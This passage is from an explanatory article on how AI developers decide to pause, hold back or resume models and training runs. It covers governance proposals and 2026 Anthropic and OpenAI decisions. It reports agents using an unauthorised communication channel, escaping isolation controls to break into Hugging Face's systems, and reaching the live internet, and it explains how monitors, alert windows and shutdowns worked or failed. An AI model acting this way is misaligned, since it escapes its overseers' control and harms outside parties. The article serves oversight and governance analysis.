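A dismissal would also test whether the trust's authority could hold. OpenAI's investors had no votes in November 2023 either, but they helped reverse the board's decision. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders would keep their majority on nearly every other shareholder question, and employees could threaten to leave with him. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it, so the protection it offers depends on who must agree to an amendment and whether the trustees can refuse one.

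There is no public record of Anthropic's trust being used against the chief executive. The trustees may have had no reason to object, may settle disagreements privately, or may hesitate to use their power. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by reporting how often trustees or directors questioned a release and what changed as a result.

### One accountable person or a separate body

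According to CBS News, Altman told the court that OpenAI's founders had resisted Musk because they did not want advanced AI under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". Yet under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive makes release decisions, which the board can reverse.

A serious argument for having one person decide is that when a committee approves a bad release, each member can blame the others, and nobody may feel personally responsible for reading the evidence closely. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every important decision. They also want a written record, completed before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and whether the company could still reverse it. The names of junior critics would stay confidential, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be published.

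Such records might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. If Altman had signed a statement of which releases had passed review, they could have compared it with the safety board's files and shown Shear any discrepancy. But signing for a decision makes someone careful only if a bad decision has consequences, and a board that can't make a dismissal last has trouble imposing them. Fear of blame can also lead the person deciding to delay models that should be released.

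Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposes that an independent board decide whether a company's staff may use a new model internally. A team of employees would first test the model, apply access restrictions and write a report. The model would then stay unused until the board approved it and set out who could use it and for what purpose. The board could later audit those permissions, ask for outside assessments and use systems that automatically lock out anyone who breaks the rules.

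The company could staff this board with outside experts, who would have less to gain from a launch than its employees would. Apollo warns that an external board is only as strong as its protection against being overruled or disbanded, citing OpenAI's former board. As an alternative, it proposes appointing government officials once models become important to national security. The company could not dismiss these officials, but they might have their own reasons to want a powerful model in use quickly.

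Rosenbacke and colleagues propose combining a named decider inside the company with an outside supervisor who would not report to the chief executive. The supervisor's team would work in the company with the same access as an employee. It could not order a release, but it could stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly.

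Most disagreements would end without a stop. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to banking, where supervisors use questions and warnings far more often than their strongest powers. Kolter's committee seems to work similarly when it asks for more data. But Switzerland's banking regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The AI supervisor would therefore also have to record its decisions not to act.

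Requiring two judgements holds back more safe models. In the voting model with 90 safe and ten unsafe models, an executive acting alone holds back 20% of the safe ones. If an equally accurate, independent supervisor can also block a release, that rises to 36%. When a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, adding the supervisor still cuts the total loss from 218 to 72. When it is only ten times as bad, the loss falls only from 38 to 36. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit needless delays with a fast appeal and an emergency stop that soon expires unless the independent body extends it.

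The supervisor would at first depend on a contract, and a company told to stop years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit this, and think that lasting oversight will need a law. They also want the stops to take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to agree doesn't fall behind. For now they ask companies only to publish who can decide, stop and override. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, though publishing such a list would be a very small burden for a developer.

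A company could also make a stop harder to ignore by designing its release system to require a code from the committee or supervisor before a model goes live. Employees who disagreed could still resign, as OpenAI employees threatened to do in 2023, but the model would stay unreleased during the dispute.

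## AI models and training runs held back in 2026

Outsiders seldom learn when a developer holds back a model, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such decisions and gave their reasons. Anthropic limited a finished model to selected organisations. OpenAI let a risky test continue in June, then stopped some of its training twice before the end of autumn.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

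On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and could often turn them into working attacks. Anthropic instead gave access to about a dozen large organisations, among them Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

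The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had rewritten six weeks earlier, didn't require the company to hold back Mythos. Anthropic said so in the model's system card, its published report on the model's tests and risks. The company could therefore have reversed its decision a week later without breaking a promise. Leaders who are worried can hold back a model that no rule covers, which is useful because rules written in advance tend to miss new dangers. But if Anthropic's leaders had been less worried, nothing in the policy would have stopped them from releasing Mythos.

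Limiting access is also how a sociocratic circle might amend a proposal to meet an objection, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether anyone there objected. The company gave up less than it would have with a complete hold, since its own staff and some large customers could still use the model. So the case doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a hold threatened its position in the market.

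Anthropic had earlier spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had done so. A day is a short time to look for faults in a new model, but the test set a definite point at which somebody had to approve wider internal use.

### OpenAI's warning signs, May to July

OpenAI's staff had reasons to stop well before they did. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in the company's internal tests had been communicating through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June, staff responding to the problem linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

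On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security response the next day, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company patched the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents then got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to the police.

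The advice of 27 June set a high bar for stopping. The responders considered whether the evidence required them to stop, rather than whether they understood the activity well enough to continue. The engineers at Thiokol lost their argument after a similar shift in the burden of proof. If a serious breach is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the responders needed to be about 99% sure that no such breach would happen to justify continuing. They had traced the suspicious activity but had not explained it.

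The responders knew much less than people know now, and executives had already told worried employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. So "not required" may have been an honest reading of what the company expected of them.

The crash stopped OpenAI's evaluations for three days without anyone having decided to pause them. They would have stayed off unless someone chose to restart them, so the company had another chance to keep them paused. A rule requiring a safety review before any test resumes after a security incident would have applied to the restart. A stricter voting rule for OpenAI's leaders would have made no difference unless the restart came to them for a decision, and there is no public evidence that it did.

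### The August pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Separately, tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The Preparedness Framework classifies this as a "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had this capability. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

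On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could test the safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development because of safety concerns.

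The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), in which it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

This time OpenAI had a written rule on developing Critical models, in its Preparedness Framework. It applied the rule cautiously, acting when it could not exclude the capability instead of waiting for proof. The responders on 27 June had applied nearly the opposite standard.

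The rule for restarting was much weaker. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had meant to update the framework before any model became Critical, because it listed no specific safeguards for that level. OpenAI had not done so when Astra reached that level, so it had to work out the conditions for resuming while its largest run was paused. People who want a run to restart are badly placed to decide how much evidence a restart needs, though nobody could have written good conditions years earlier, before such a model existed.

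OpenAI did publish some of that evidence. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though a test modelled on one incident may miss a different kind. A model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, which matters because the company's research sometimes involves thousands of agents.

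### The run that continued for two and a half hours

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's controls and consulted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

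OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The monitoring worked, but OpenAI paused anyway because the first assumption had turned out to be false.

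The argument in OpenAI's safety case turned out to be wrong, as critics such as Westover might have expected, but this was still a good use of a safety case. Because OpenAI had written down the assumptions it relied on, staff could recognise the failure without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was. A company could adopt a rule that any run stops when an assumption in its safety case proves false.

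The dates of the wider pause are less clear. OpenAI later gave them as 20 September to 1 October. In its incident report from the time, OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a different set of incidents on Friday 25 September. If so, other runs may have continued for up to five days after OpenAI learned of the gap, and public pressure may have influenced the decision.

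OpenAI did not set a date for resuming, but said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and run more adversarial tests. By 1 October, it had added blocks at two independent layers of its network, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI will not resume training the model that reached the internet and plans to start a new run instead. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, had argued in August that developers should take enough time to meet a safety standard rather than choose a fixed delay, according to Axios. Conditions prevent a company from restarting just because two weeks have passed, but somebody still has to judge whether the company has met them.

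### Stopping a run without a vote

In August OpenAI had introduced a rule for this kind of alert. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

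Under this rule, uncertainty counts in favour of a pause, whereas before, anyone who wanted to stop a run had to make the case for stopping it. If there had been an alert on 27 June, the responders could not have shown that it was false, because the suspicious activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

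The half-hour also makes this much caution practical. Suppose only five of every 1,000 alerts are real, and missing a real one does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. If a needless pause counts as one unit of harm, ignoring every alert would do 500 units and pausing for every alert would do 995, so the company would do better to ignore them. But if staff can dismiss 900 of the 995 false alarms within 30 minutes, pausing for the remaining 100 alerts does 95 units of harm, plus whatever harm the five real breaches do in the meantime.

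That harm could be serious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem, so an agent could have an hour before anyone has to stop it. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers.

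The rule doesn't specify how the three teams reach a joint judgement. If all of them have to agree that an alert is false, any one team can force a pause by disagreeing. If one is enough, the researchers who want the run to continue can dismiss the alert themselves. The company would do well to decide this in advance, because half an hour isn't long enough to judge the alert and argue about procedure.

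Under the August rule, a run continues after the half-hour is up until a person pauses it, although news reports described it as stopping at that point. The lack of an automatic stop mattered on 20 September. The alert came within 15 minutes, so under the rule the run should have ended no more than 45 minutes after the agent got out, but it lasted about two hours and 48 minutes. The automatic pause in OpenAI's later guidelines for training runs would not have helped, because an employee had acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

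By November OpenAI had a system that dealt with part of the problem. *Control Room* describes how the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The command acts on the shared systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no working stop function. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic trigger orders the stop. If staff on 20 September had spent two and a half hours discussing what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time. OpenAI has therefore automated one of these decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, if its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system now stops the job and pages security staff without anyone's approval.

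Automatic stops work best when the company can define the danger precisely, as NASA does with wind and fuel pressure before a countdown. A company can define reaching the internet from a sealed environment this precisely, but not a model seeming less honest than last month. It would still have to use one of the four rules to decide whether to stop a job for that second reason, and to decide when any stopped job may resume.

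### Whether a developer can pause alone

In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards described in the report. According to Axios, Anthropic held that these safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

Anthropic concluded that a developer with adequate safeguards has no reason to pause just because a competitor did, since a pause is only a means of avoiding harm. But this depends on the company following its safeguards. Its models had recently broken into outside systems during tests because somebody had accidentally left them with internet access, a mistake that written safeguards don't protect against. By November Anthropic had postponed a training run of its own.

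Developers more often justify continuing by citing their competitors. Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its policy in February, and OpenAI now makes it too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to build tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

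OpenAI's record suggests that the argument applies mainly to long pauses. The company stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and most frontier training for 11 days in September, 25 days in total. That would be more than a quarter of a three-month lead, so the delay could matter. But much of the company's other work, including work on customer products, continued in August, and it released Astra soon afterwards. OpenAI remained competitive despite losing a few weeks on part of its research.

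A developer can also lose by not pausing. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. A developer that relies on a few hundred specialists may lose more from their resignations than from a short delay. Freedman also thought market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted. A three-month pause would be a much stronger test of that than an 11-day one.

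If every developer will slow down only when the others do, a pause in effect requires all of them to agree, and the least worried company can keep the rest going. Competition is therefore a good reason to want an agreement, but a much weaker reason to do nothing until there is one.

An agreement to slow down faces political and legal obstacles. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers and for government measures that change developers' incentives. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

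OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time their models approach an agreed limit, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. It did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. Without an outside judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had passed, and would need a go/no-go rule for that decision as well.

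### The October dismissals

Eight days after OpenAI's September pause ended, the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

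Korbak's explanation is that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

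Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it meant or who received it. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, especially when its models can find ways into other people's computers, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make those models safer.

The effect on other employees is much the same whichever account is correct. They know that three colleagues who dealt with outsiders about safety lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly. Employees might then leave out something an investigator needs to hear, which could weaken outside investigations as well as internal dissent reports.

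A veto can become weaker if the people who hold it keep even a few of their doubts to themselves. Suppose three people can each block a training run, and each independently recognises 80% of unsafe runs. All three miss only 0.8% of unsafe runs. If each keeps quiet about a quarter of the unsafe runs they recognise, each blocks only 60%, and 6.4% of unsafe runs go ahead, eight times as many under the same formal rule. Senior leaders may be harder to intimidate than researchers, but they depend on researchers for much of what they know.

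Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other experienced safety staff had also recently left. Part of their job was to object, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. A company that gives its head of safety a veto needs someone in that role who expects to keep the job after using it.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without revealing anything about the three. It could publish what staff may tell invited evaluators and have someone outside the management chain advise on unclear cases within a day. Employees should not be fired for following that advice. The company could still punish leaks, and evaluators would know that staff were free to answer their questions.

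### Votes that remain secret

Neither company has published a vote on any of these decisions. OpenAI's posts use "we" for the people who stopped the runs and for those who restarted them:

| Decision in 2026 | Written rule behind it | Who decided to stop or hold | Who decided to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos withheld, April | None required it | Anthropic, without naming individuals | No general release planned when announced |
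| Evaluation allowed to continue, 27 June | None made public | Responders advised that a stop was not required | Not disclosed (restarted on 7 July after the crash) |
| Some training paused for two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI cited its safety standards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Largest run held until 28 August | Preparedness Framework, at least in part | OpenAI's leadership, if it followed the framework | The same, if it followed the framework |
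| Affected run stopped, 20 September | 30-minute rule, if the alert had top priority | An employee, by hand | Nobody, since the model will not resume training |
| Other frontier training paused until 1 October | OpenAI cited its safety case | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

It would be especially useful to know how OpenAI decided to end the September pause. On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, the company published its guidelines recommending individual vetoes over training runs, so the restart was an obvious opportunity to use them. The public doesn't know whether each senior reviewer had to approve the restart, whether anyone refused at first, or whether Altman could have overruled a refusal.

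The published facts also don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended any of the pauses, or whether the leadership ever rejected its advice. In August, Altman may have chosen a two-week pause when the advisers wanted a longer one, which would make the case an example of an overridden objection. He may also have been more cautious than the advisers, if they thought two weeks was too long.

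The campaign Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain how it told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the incidents and what the committee did in response. It suggests including this in the annual mission report that OpenAI must produce under its agreement with California's attorney general. The report could give the number of objections and vetoes, and how each ended, without naming junior staff.

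OpenAI already has a procedure for deciding what to disclose about incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if colleagues disagree, according to 日本時事新聞. The group can only advise on model releases, however. The disclosure procedure covers cases where a safeguard failed. If a reviewer vetoed a dangerous run before anything went wrong, OpenAI would have no incident to report, and the public would probably never hear of the veto.
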